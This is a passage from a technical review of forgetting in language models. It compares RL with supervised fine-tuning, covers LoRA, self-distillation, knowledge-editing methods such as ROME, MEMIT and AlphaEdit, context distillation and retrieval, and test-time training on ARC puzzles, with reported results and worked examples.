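GRPO lost 10.9 points on the five tasks, about half of SFT's 22.5. Its final navigation accuracy was 15 per cent, below the original model's 21. These results show that RL can cause forgetting, but they are consistent with the claim in *RL's Razor* that it causes less than SFT.

Luo and colleagues argue that KL divergence can predict forgetting reliably only if researchers measure it on the old tasks. They prove that a model's average reward on an old task changes by no more than

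B × √(H × D/2)

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 200 tokens, a D of 0.0001 limits the change to 0.1. A D of 0.01 gives a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. The formula can guarantee that a model has kept a skill, but a large D doesn't show that it has lost one.

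The two-weight network shows how a measurement on the new task can predict changes on the old task in one study but not in another. If an update changes the prediction for the new input by 1, it changes the prediction for the old input by cos t, where t is the angle between the inputs. For any one pair of tasks, the angle is fixed, so the change on the new input predicts the change on the old one perfectly. But at 90 degrees the old prediction does not change, and at 10 degrees it changes almost as much as the new one. The digit experiment always used the same two tasks, digits and clothing, so we can infer little about other pairs from its close fit.

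Luo and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty on the current task to GRPO gave no consistent gain across model sizes, although it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 48.5 to 52.2 per cent. The penalty also made new tasks harder to learn. Luo and colleagues say *RL's Razor* credits RL's advantage partly to such a penalty, but that paper's main experiments did not use one.

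Their own method, continual policy optimisation (CPO), is related to elastic weight consolidation. After each task it identifies the weights that changed most, and in later tasks it penalises the absolute size of any further change to them. Final accuracy was 67.3 per cent with this penalty and 57.4 per cent with a squared penalty, which barely resists small changes. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2 per cent, hardly better than protecting none.

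### What LoRA saves and what it gives up

Robot models have had more success with sequences of tasks. In *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a large pretrained robot model learned one simulated task after another through GRPO, without replay or any other protection against forgetting. On average, success on earlier tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points in one set of tasks, fell by 1.0 in another, and rose in a third. Forgetting also stayed low over a sequence of 30 tasks.

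The recipe included low-rank adaptation (LoRA), whose trainable addition to each frozen weight matrix W is the product of two narrow matrices:

new W = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold 262,144 numbers, 1.6 per cent as many as W.

Hu and colleagues removed one ingredient at a time. All figures are in per cent or percentage points.

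| Version | Forgetting | Final success on trained tasks | Success on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, RL and LoRA | 0.3 | 81.2 | 57.1 |
| SFT instead of RL | 78.7 | 29.9 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained instead of LoRA | 40.9 | 7.3 | 0.0 |
| Small model instead of large | 11.4 | 13.1 | 0.0 |

The small model's forgetting looks mild partly because it learned so little. The version trained using SFT with LoRA forgot more than any other, so LoRA alone offers little protection against forgetting. Kim and colleagues also found this with a language model.

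RL without LoRA also failed. Hu and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning changes a few layers much more than the rest. When they raised LoRA's rank to 512, its changes were on average about as complex as full fine-tuning's, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. But full fine-tuning's changes were also about ten times larger in total, so smaller steps might have prevented some of the damage. A robot that begins to fail also has fewer successes to learn from, as in Dohare and colleagues' walking experiment.

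Model size matters in part because random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions. In a space of a million dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.001, where 1 means identical. Hu and colleagues estimated how strongly the new tasks' gradients pushed on weights that mattered to the pretraining tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one.

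LoRA's drawback is that it reduces a model's capacity to learn. This may not matter in RL with a single success-or-failure reward. The robot made about 50,000 attempts, each providing at most one yes-or-no result, while LoRA trained about 100 million numbers. A written demonstration contains far more information than a single reward. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Dan Biderman and colleagues that LoRA often performs worse than full fine-tuning in supervised training. Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off below the output layer, where LoRA reduced both the damage and the gains from new training.

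### A model as its own teacher

In RL, the model gets only one reward per attempt, so it learns slowly. Self-distillation gives the model a target for every token of its own attempt. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets extra information such as feedback or a worked solution. Another copy, the student, gets only the question and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. Context distillation uses the same idea to train a model to respond as if a text were in its prompt when it isn't.

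Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, compared GRPO with SDPO, a form of self-distillation. After training on mathematics alone, the model's score on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent with SDPO, and to 44.7 with GRPO. But when they trained on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn, SDPO's mathematics score fell to 34.4 per cent, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9, compared with 48.9 for the original model. The model trained with GRPO scored higher than the original in every category tested.

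SDPO and GRPO both train a model on its own attempts, so this kind of training can't prevent forgetting by itself. SDPO also changed the model's weights and responses more than GRPO did. This fits the idea that large changes in behaviour lead to forgetting, but it counts against the assumption that training a model on its own attempts keeps those changes small.

Wang and colleagues point to the number of targets SDPO gives the student. In a 1,000-token answer, the student learns to copy the teacher's preference at every token, including the teacher's habits of formatting and needless self-checks. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher may pick up those habits and pass them back more strongly. When the teacher's weights moved 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at every step, the model collapsed after the third task. In training on mathematics alone, making an equivalent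 update once every ten steps and freezing the teacher in between raised the AIME score from 34.4 to 55.0 per cent.

SDPO did the most damage to tasks moderately similar to the training data. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell after every kind of training tried, while scores on very similar and very different tasks mostly improved. Evron and colleagues found the same pattern in linear models, where forgetting was worst when tasks were moderately similar.

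### How correct examples can cause wrong answers

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a language model can start giving wrong answers to old questions even if every training example was correct. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen when several wordings express the same answer. In the paper's model, SFT teaches both the right answer and the teacher's preferred wording, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards any wording of the right answer.

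Suppose a model scores four possible replies and gives the one with the highest score. For a question whose correct answer is no, "no" and "incorrect" both score 1.3, while "yes" and "correct" both score 1.0. The model then trains on a new task where the teacher always writes "yes" instead of "correct". If this raises "yes" to 1.5 and lowers "correct" to 0.5, their average is still 1.0, but the model now wrongly answers "yes" to the old question because it learned to prefer one of two equivalent words.

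Liang and colleagues prove that SFT can cause such errors in a simple linear model while RL causes none. Their proof assumes that the model starts with no preference between wordings and that RL follows its exact gradient. Under these assumptions, the wordings stay equally likely throughout training. But if one wording starts out more likely, RL strengthens that preference, as the second row of the earlier probability table shows. Real language models start with strong preferences, so the proof identifies one cause of the difference between SFT and RL but doesn't show that RL avoids these errors in real models.

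Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that gives a share b of its probability to old behaviour and the rest to new behaviour. If the two don't overlap, the SFT loss on new examples contains the term

log(1/(1 − b))

The SFT loss is 0.69 when b is 0.5 and zero when b is 0, so training lowers the loss by removing the old behaviour, even if the model had learned it perfectly. Replaying old examples during training prevents this. If a fifth of the examples are old, the loss is lowest when b is 0.2.

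In the same model, RL keeps the old behaviour only because its target explicitly includes a share of it, which rewards for a new task don't usually do. A language model's prompt also normally indicates which behaviour applies, so training on chemistry answers need not make poetry less likely when the prompt asks for a poem. The analysis is most relevant where the language model must choose between old and new behaviour for the same prompt.

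In one experiment on a real language model, however, RL caused less forgetting than SFT even though it produced a larger KL divergence from the original model. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with RL and with SFT, and identified the attention heads that produced its answers. After two passes through the data, the RL model still used 72.5 per cent of the heads the original had used, compared with 59.0 per cent for the SFT model.

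This does not directly refute the law in *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL divergence on old tasks, while the law uses KL divergence on the new task. They also started RL training from the SFT model instead of the original, and tested only one model. Still, the result is a reason for caution about KL divergence in general, because a model's probabilities can change a great deal without any loss of ability, as when it switches from answering "4" to answering "The answer is 4".

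### Forgetting in widely used models

Most of these experiments train a model on one narrow task at a time, but companies usually train on broader mixtures. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, ICLR 2026) compared nearly 30 publicly available models with the versions their developers had started from, and found far less forgetting than earlier research on continual learning had suggested.

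They followed individual questions, because an average can hide losses. If a model's accuracy falls from 80 to 75 per cent, it may have lost 15 per cent of the answers and gained another 10. On a multiple-choice test, some of those losses are lucky guesses that later failed. With k choices per question, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of such losses as

(1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

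With four choices, this is 0.2/3 × 0.25, or about 1.7 per cent, so the corrected loss is 13.3 per cent. They call losses of 10 to 20 per cent moderate, and smaller losses low.

By this standard, training models to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason step by step caused a similar amount of forgetting but led to larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Models trained on small sets of reasoning examples forgot little but also gained little outside mathematics. SFT and RL had such similar effects in reasoning training that the paper reports them together.

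Both kinds of model had exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, forgot a lot in many subjects, partly because it followed prompts poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. OpenCodeReasoner, trained with SFT on programming data, also forgot a lot. Some code models put their answers inside Python programs or gave a number when the question asked for a letter. These answers may still be correct, but an automatic marker can miss them.

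Averaging the old and new weights did not reliably restore lost abilities. For two of the three models that Harmon and colleagues tested, mixing in even a small share of the old weights made performance worse.

The public models differed in size, training data and how much they had learned, so their similar results for SFT and RL don't contradict the controlled comparison in *RL's Razor*. Breadth of data probably explains much of the difference. SFT on many subjects continues to train old skills, as replay does, whereas SFT on chemistry answers alone doesn't. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of subjects tended to forget less, but they found no single factor that explained all the results.

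## A language model corrected one fact at a time

Suppose a country elects a new president, but a language model keeps naming the old one. Fine-tuning the whole model to correct that one answer could damage its other abilities. Knowledge editing, also called model editing, instead calculates a small change to the weights that replaces a single fact.

After a good edit to the name of a country's president, the model should give the new name however the question is worded. It should also give the new president's birthplace when asked where the president was born, and its answers about other countries' presidents should stay the same. Editing methods come close to this for a single fact, but the edited model often gets questions that depend on the new fact wrong. After thousands of edits, some models have lost both the edited facts and much of their general ability.

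### Where a model looks up a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the parts of a model that recall facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its internal values. They reran each prompt with random noise added to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They then repeated the noisy run but restored the original values at one layer and one token, to see how much of the right answer's probability came back.

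Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single middle layer at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring a layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, recovered up to 6.6 points. Restoring attention, which brings in information from other tokens, recovered 1.6.

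Meng and colleagues therefore treat a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values. When the model processes a name, the first half of the layer produces a key k, a list of numbers that represents the subject. A weight matrix W then turns the key into a value v = Wk, which encodes facts about that subject. Changing a fact requires a new W that turns the same key into a different value.

### Rewriting one key

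Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), finds the key by averaging the layer's response to the subject's name after a range of short random texts. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty on KL divergence keeps the model's description of what the subject is close to the original. ROME then makes the weight change that returns exactly v* for the key k* and adds the least squared error on other keys:

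new W = W + (v* − Wk*) × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here C is the sum of kkᵀ over many other keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. It measures how large those keys' components are in each direction, and its inverse shifts the change towards directions where they are small.

The two-weight network can serve as a layer with W = (1, 0). Suppose nine old facts share the key (1, 0) with value 1, and a tenth has the key (0, 1) with value 0. C then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new fact has the key (1, 1) with value 0, but the layer returns 1 for that key.

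A full gradient step does not use C and lowers both weights by 0.5, so the outputs for the nine old facts drop from 1 to 0.5. ROME's formula lowers the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.9. The new key then returns 0 and the outputs for the nine old facts drop only to 0.9, but the output for the tenth falls from 0 to −0.9. The total squared error on all ten old facts is 0.9, compared with 2.5 after the gradient step.

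Unlike elastic weight consolidation, ROME can account for how pairs of weights act together, because it edits only one matrix. In GPT-2 XL, C has 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 41 million entries.

To test the method, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, such as one placing the Space Needle in Paris. False statements are a harder test because the model initially gives the true answer a higher probability. The table gives the results, in per cent, for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more probable for similar subjects.

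| Method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Edits less reliably change what follows from the new fact. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. The edit had affected other sentences about him, but the model made up the details. ROME's edits also work in only one direction, so linking the Space Needle to a city doesn't link that city to the Space Needle. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) cites later research on these "ripple effects", which found that edited models don't use new facts consistently.

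### Thousands of facts in one calculation

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to large batches with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K are the new keys, and R holds the gaps between the values they need and the values they now return, the weight change is

Δ = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ serves the same purpose as C but is scaled by a number that sets how much the old facts count. MEMIT minimises the total squared error on old and new facts together, without requiring the new facts to hold exactly.

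If every fact in the tiny layer counts equally, the new key returns 0.47 instead of the target of 0, while the nine old facts stay at 0.95. Counting the old facts a tenth as much lowers the new key's output to 0.08 and the old facts' outputs to 0.91.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers so that no single layer has to change much. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it uses six layers. The change to the first is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the change to the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest.

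Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from the question-answering dataset zsRE into GPT-J at once. Accuracy on questions about these facts rose from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent, and accuracy on reworded versions reached 89.7 per cent. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. When they made the same edits one after another with ROME, the model correctly answered 21.0 per cent of the questions about the edited facts and 0.9 per cent of the unrelated ones. With fine-tuning, it correctly answered 69.6 per cent of the edited questions and 24.1 per cent of the unrelated ones.

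According to *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J, or roughly three seconds each.

### Repeated edits and sudden collapse

Facts change at different times, so a deployed model would need edits in sequence. Gupta and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J up to 1,000 times in a row, using facts from CounterFact. Nearly every new edit succeeded until a turning point, which came after 100 to 1,000 edits. Before then, the models slowly forgot earlier edits, made more mistakes about similar subjects and got worse at four standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. At the turning point, a single edit wiped out most earlier edits and the ability to do any of the four tasks.

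Gupta and colleagues call this a disabling edit. The same edit broke a fresh model, so accumulated damage was not the cause. On average, disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits. In a follow-up paper the same year, *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and Anumanchipalli traced the problem to irregularities in ROME's code and reported that a corrected version no longer caused collapse.

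When Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, the model lasted longer than it had with ROME, collapsing after about 1,400 edits, and it forgot about a third as many earlier edits. The edit that preceded the collapse did not make a fresh model collapse, so in this case the damage had built up over successive edits. GPT-J largely kept its performance on the four tasks, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it collapsed.

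Their explanation is that a model's layers are trained to work together. Each edit moves a few layers further from their original weights while the others stay the same, until the later layers can no longer use the edited layers' output. The distance from the original weights rose slowly and then jumped when the models collapsed. This fits the explanation, but the jump alone doesn't show whether it came before or after the collapse began.

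### Editing only in unused directions

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting the directions in which edits can change the weights. They computed keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and found the directions that those keys hardly use. If P is the matrix that keeps only the unused directions, then Pk = 0 for every old key k, and so

(W + ΔP)k = Wk

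whatever the edit Δ. In the tiny layer, if we protect only the nine facts with the key (1, 0), the unused direction is (0, 1). The edit can then leave the first weight at 1 and move the second to −1, so the new key returns 0 and the nine facts don't change. The conflict test of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato led to the same weights. But if we also protect the tenth fact, whose key is (0, 1), no unused direction remains and the layer can't learn the new fact at all.

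In a real model, few directions are completely unused, so AlphaEdit accepts any whose usage is below a small threshold. The protection is therefore approximate, and covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the Wikipedia sample. AlphaEdit protects earlier edits less strongly, by penalizing changes to their values.

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. The columns have the same meaning as in the ROME table.

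| Model and method | Edited prompt | Reworded prompt | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no edits | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, no edits | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

AlphaEdit's advantage was large on Llama 3 but small on GPT-J, where MEMIT already worked well. Its edits still affected similar subjects, and the score for those subjects fell by 22 points on Llama 3. Llama 3 kept its general ability, with its original scores on six language tests maintained after 3,000 AlphaEdit edits. With the older methods, those scores had fallen towards zero by 2,000 edits.

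Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edits for which the new answer was more probable than the old one.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
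| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

The test compares two answers, so a score near 50 is no better than guessing. All four models had fallen to that level by 5,000 edits. One possible reason is that they ran out of unused directions. A set of d such directions can hold exact values for at most d unrelated keys, so edits beyond that must disturb earlier ones. But this doesn't explain why GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery was real or a fault in the evaluation.

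Llama 3 8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the 10,000th edit, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, it became worse at distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. On Qwen2.5-3B, 99.8 per cent of edits succeeded, compared with only 45.3 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales each feed-forward layer's output before passing it on, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that this breaks AlphaEdit's assumption that a change to the weights adds directly to later calculations.

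### When the model has to write the answer

Many editing tests don't have the model write an answer. Some only compare the probabilities of two answers, so an edit can pass even if the model would write something else. Others use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes this as giving the model the question and the correct answer, and having it predict every token of the answer in one pass.

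Suppose the new answer is "Ana Silva", but the edited model starts its answer with "Carlos", so a user would see the wrong name. A test that uses teacher forcing gives the model "Ana" anyway. The model may then predict "Silva" and get half the credit if the test scores each token separately.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compared the two kinds of test and found that every method scored lower when models generated their own answers. Scores fell most for the methods that had scored lowest with teacher forcing. Errors build up when a model continues from its own mistakes.

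An edit can fail even when only the form of the sentence changes. Gupta and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL with zsRE questions, then asked it to complete a sentence about the same fact. About 70 per cent of the edits that worked for the question failed for the sentence. For example, after an edit that set Martha Neumark's date of birth to 1904, the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

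Suresh and Hariharan also found that models edited with AlphaEdit produced incoherent text, although the models' probability scores matched those in the original paper. Replacing a faulty text generator in the published code improved the output of unedited models but not of edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the incoherence came from the editing itself or from another fault in the code.

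### Learning from a document by context distillation

News usually arrives as articles rather than lists of subjects and new answers. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) describes DiSC, a method for training a model on whole documents. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model, reads the beginning of a document and predicts each token of the next sentence. The student, the model being trained, learns to give the same probabilities without seeing the beginning. The loss is the KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged over five sentences in each document.

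Suppose an article begins "Ana Silva won Sunday's election" and later says "President Silva takes office in May". After "President", the teacher gives "Silva" a probability of 0.9 and the old president's name 0.1, while the student gives "Silva" 0.1 and the old name 0.9. The KL divergence is 1.76, so training raises the student's probability for "Silva". For the word "in", the teacher and the student may both give a probability of 0.5. If they also agree on every other possible next word, the divergence is zero and this position doesn't change the student. Ordinary fine-tuning would still have a loss of 0.69 on "in" and would keep raising its probability.

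Padmanabhan and colleagues tested DiSC on four models that had already learned to follow instructions. One set of documents, KUP, contained 5,000 invented news passages that contradicted what the models knew. For each method, the researchers chose the learning rate that taught the most new facts without lowering scores on instruction following, mathematics or programming by more than about 5 points. The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in per cent, with an extra row for fine-tuning without that limit.

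| Version | New facts | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, no limit on forgetting | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Earlier distillation method | 32.1 | 79.4 | 49.2 | 82.3 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

With a well-chosen learning rate, ordinary fine-tuning caused no more forgetting overall than DiSC, so DiSC's main advantage was that the model learned more. DiSC's 5.5-point loss in mathematics is slightly larger than the loss of less than 5 points stated in the paper's summary.

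The second set of documents came from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. When forgetting was limited, DiSC taught the most new facts in all eight combinations of model and dataset, but some of its leads were small. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, it beat fine-tuning by about one percentage point, or two questions.

Fine-tuning did the most harm to skills that the models had gained after pretraining. Qwen scored 27.4 per cent in mathematics before instruction training, 49.9 per cent after it, and 24.5 per cent after unrestricted fine-tuning. Across the seven general tests, the correlation between gains from instruction training and losses from fine-tuning was 0.83 to 0.98 in three of the models and 0.56 in the fourth.

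Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested the claim in *RL's Razor* that KL divergence on the new data predicts forgetting. They used six trained versions of each of two models and measured forgetting in instruction following and mathematics. On KUP, all four correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. On BioASQ, three were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55, and the fourth was 0.39. With only six points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 per cent level. None does, so the results neither confirm nor refute the claim.

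### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and give it the new fact when a user asks about it. With retrieval, a search system finds a relevant passage and adds it to the prompt. Fang and colleagues mention two editing methods, IKE and MemPrompt, that also put new facts in the prompt. Other methods, such as SERAC, keep the original weights but add separate storage. SERAC sends questions about changed facts through a different set of weights.

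Retrieval avoids the initial training but uses more compute for each answer. Training on text takes about three times as much compute as reading it, so one pass of DiSC over 5,000 passages, including the teacher's reading, takes at most about as much compute as reading 20,000 passages. If each question retrieves one passage of similar length, retrieval uses more compute than DiSC after about 20,000 questions. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried ten learning rates, and repeating that search would raise the break-even point to about 200,000 questions. A single MEMIT edit takes seconds, but developers would still need to test the edited model.

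Retrieval also depends on finding the right passages. To say where the new president was born, a model may need one passage that names her and another that gives her birthplace. If the search finds each one 90 per cent of the time, independently, it finds both 81 per cent of the time. A model with edited weights needs no search, but it may fail to connect the new name with the birthplace. When forgetting was limited, every model updated with DiSC answered fewer than half of the KUP questions correctly. The paper doesn't test how well the original models would answer with the passages in their prompts, which would show how much of the available information the updated models miss.

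Mistakes are easiest to reverse with retrieval, because a developer can delete or correct the passage. A ROME edit is also reversible if the developer keeps a record of it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) explains that the edit adds to a weight matrix the product of one column of numbers and one row, which together contain 8,000 numbers in GPT-2 XL. Subtracting that product restores the original matrix exactly if no other edits have followed, but it can disturb later edits with overlapping keys. Distillation mixes the effects of thousands of documents in the same weights, so removing one document's effect cleanly may require retraining from an earlier copy of the model without that document.

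Retrieval is usually the safer choice for a fact that may soon change again, such as the name of a president. Distillation makes more sense for a large, stable collection of facts that users ask about constantly. Direct editing suits a small number of corrections to a model that can't search for information, as long as developers test the model's written answers as well as its probabilities.

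## A model that trains on the problem in front of it

Knowledge editing changes a model permanently, so it has to preserve everything else the model has learned. In test-time training, a model instead trains briefly on material from the problem it has to solve, gives its answer, and returns to its original weights. The problem may follow a rule that is new to the model, but it often comes with a few worked examples whose correct answers the model can train on.

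### Making a training set from one puzzle

Much of the evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI), a set of grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a different rule for turning one coloured grid into another, and shows a few pairs of grids as examples. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer.

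*The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) turns each puzzle's examples into a small training set. Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The method hides the answer to one and trains the model to produce it from the other two. Any of the three answers can be hidden, and the other two pairs can come in either order, which makes six training tasks. Showing each task in eight rotated and mirrored versions makes 48, and swapping colours makes more. If the rule moves every shape to the right, mirroring the puzzle makes it move shapes to the left. The mirrored puzzle is still valid because all its pairs follow the same rule.

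If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the first grids of the pairs and y₁, y₂ and y₃ the second, the loss for one task is

−log P(y₂ | x₁, y₁, x₂) − log P(y₃ | x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃)

It leaves out y₁ because nobody could infer the rule without seeing an example. Training makes two passes through at most 250 such tasks and changes only a LoRA addition to the weights. The model then answers several rotated and mirrored versions of the real question. The system undoes the rotation or mirroring in each answer, and a vote picks the two to submit. The next puzzle starts from the original weights with a new LoRA addition.

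Akyürek and colleagues compared versions of the method on 80 puzzles, using a 1-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on artificial puzzles. With test-time training, the model solved 29 puzzles, about six times as many as without it.

| Version | Puzzles solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Loss on the hidden answer only | 26 |
| One LoRA addition shared by all puzzles | 22 |
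| Each pair used as a separate example | 18 |
| No rotations or other transformations | 13 |

A model that trains on each pair separately can learn the answers without practising how to infer a rule from other examples. The shared addition probably did worse because the puzzles look alike but follow different rules, so their gradients conflict.

On all 400 public test puzzles, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from solving 18.3 per cent to 47.1 per cent. Some of that gain may come from the voting. When combined with another team's model and program-writing system, the method solved about 62 per cent, close to the human average of 60.2. But the combined system that Akyürek and colleagues submitted for the hidden puzzles scored 47.5 per cent. They suggest that the hidden puzzles differ more from the training data. The model may also have seen the public puzzles during pretraining,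 and Akyürek's team had tuned its settings on 80 of them.

### The ARC Prize competitions

In *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers of an annual competition on these puzzles described test-time training as a dominant approach among language models and expected it to become the main way such models handle tasks outside their pretraining. In 2025 they released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the previous year's methods scored in the low single digits, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

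The 2025 winner, NVARC, solved 24 per cent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about 20 cents each. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, credit test-time training for the top scores in both years. But NVARC also trained heavily on artificial puzzles, so its score doesn't show how much the test-time updates helped. MindsAI, another team that trained at test time, came third with 12.6 per cent.

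Some systems do without pretraining. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues also describe, starts each puzzle with random weights and trains a network of only 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone. It solved 20 per cent of a set of the original puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each, and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training one small network from scratch on all the puzzles together, including the examples from the test puzzles. It solved 44 per cent of the original public test puzzles and 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Sharing one network worked partly because a separate learned embedding for each puzzle indicated which rule applied.

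Large commercial models soon scored higher without training separately on each puzzle, but they cost more to run. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 a puzzle. A system that repeatedly refined answers from Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent for about $30 a puzzle. Competition entries are limited to much less, $50 for 120 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

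The 2026 competition keeps its ARC-AGI-2 track, with results due in December, and adds ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games with no instructions. ARC Prize (2026) describes the three leading open-source entries at the end of June, none of which trains its model during play. The first has a language model write and run Python code, while the other two show a model pictures of the board and keep written notes. A game provides no solved examples to leave out, so the ARC recipe doesn't carry over directly, although an agent could train on the results of its own moves.

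OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which also keeps notes, got the highest score on ARC-AGI-3 under the organisers' standard setup. It scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What discarding the update leaves unsolved

Restoring the original weights undoes any forgetting the training caused. In the two-weight network, restoring the weights after fitting task B brings the prediction on A back to 1. LoRA never changes the original weights, so they don't need to be copied. A model may be worse at everything else while it works on a puzzle, but it doesn't have to do anything else until the update is gone. The periodic resets of image classifiers work the same way, but over thousands of images.

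But training for every problem uses a lot of compute. Akyürek and colleagues needed about 12 hours for 100 puzzles on one high-end graphics processor, or about seven minutes each. The model also keeps nothing it learns from one puzzle to the next, so if 1,000 puzzles followed the same rule, it would spend about 120 hours learning that rule 1,000 times.

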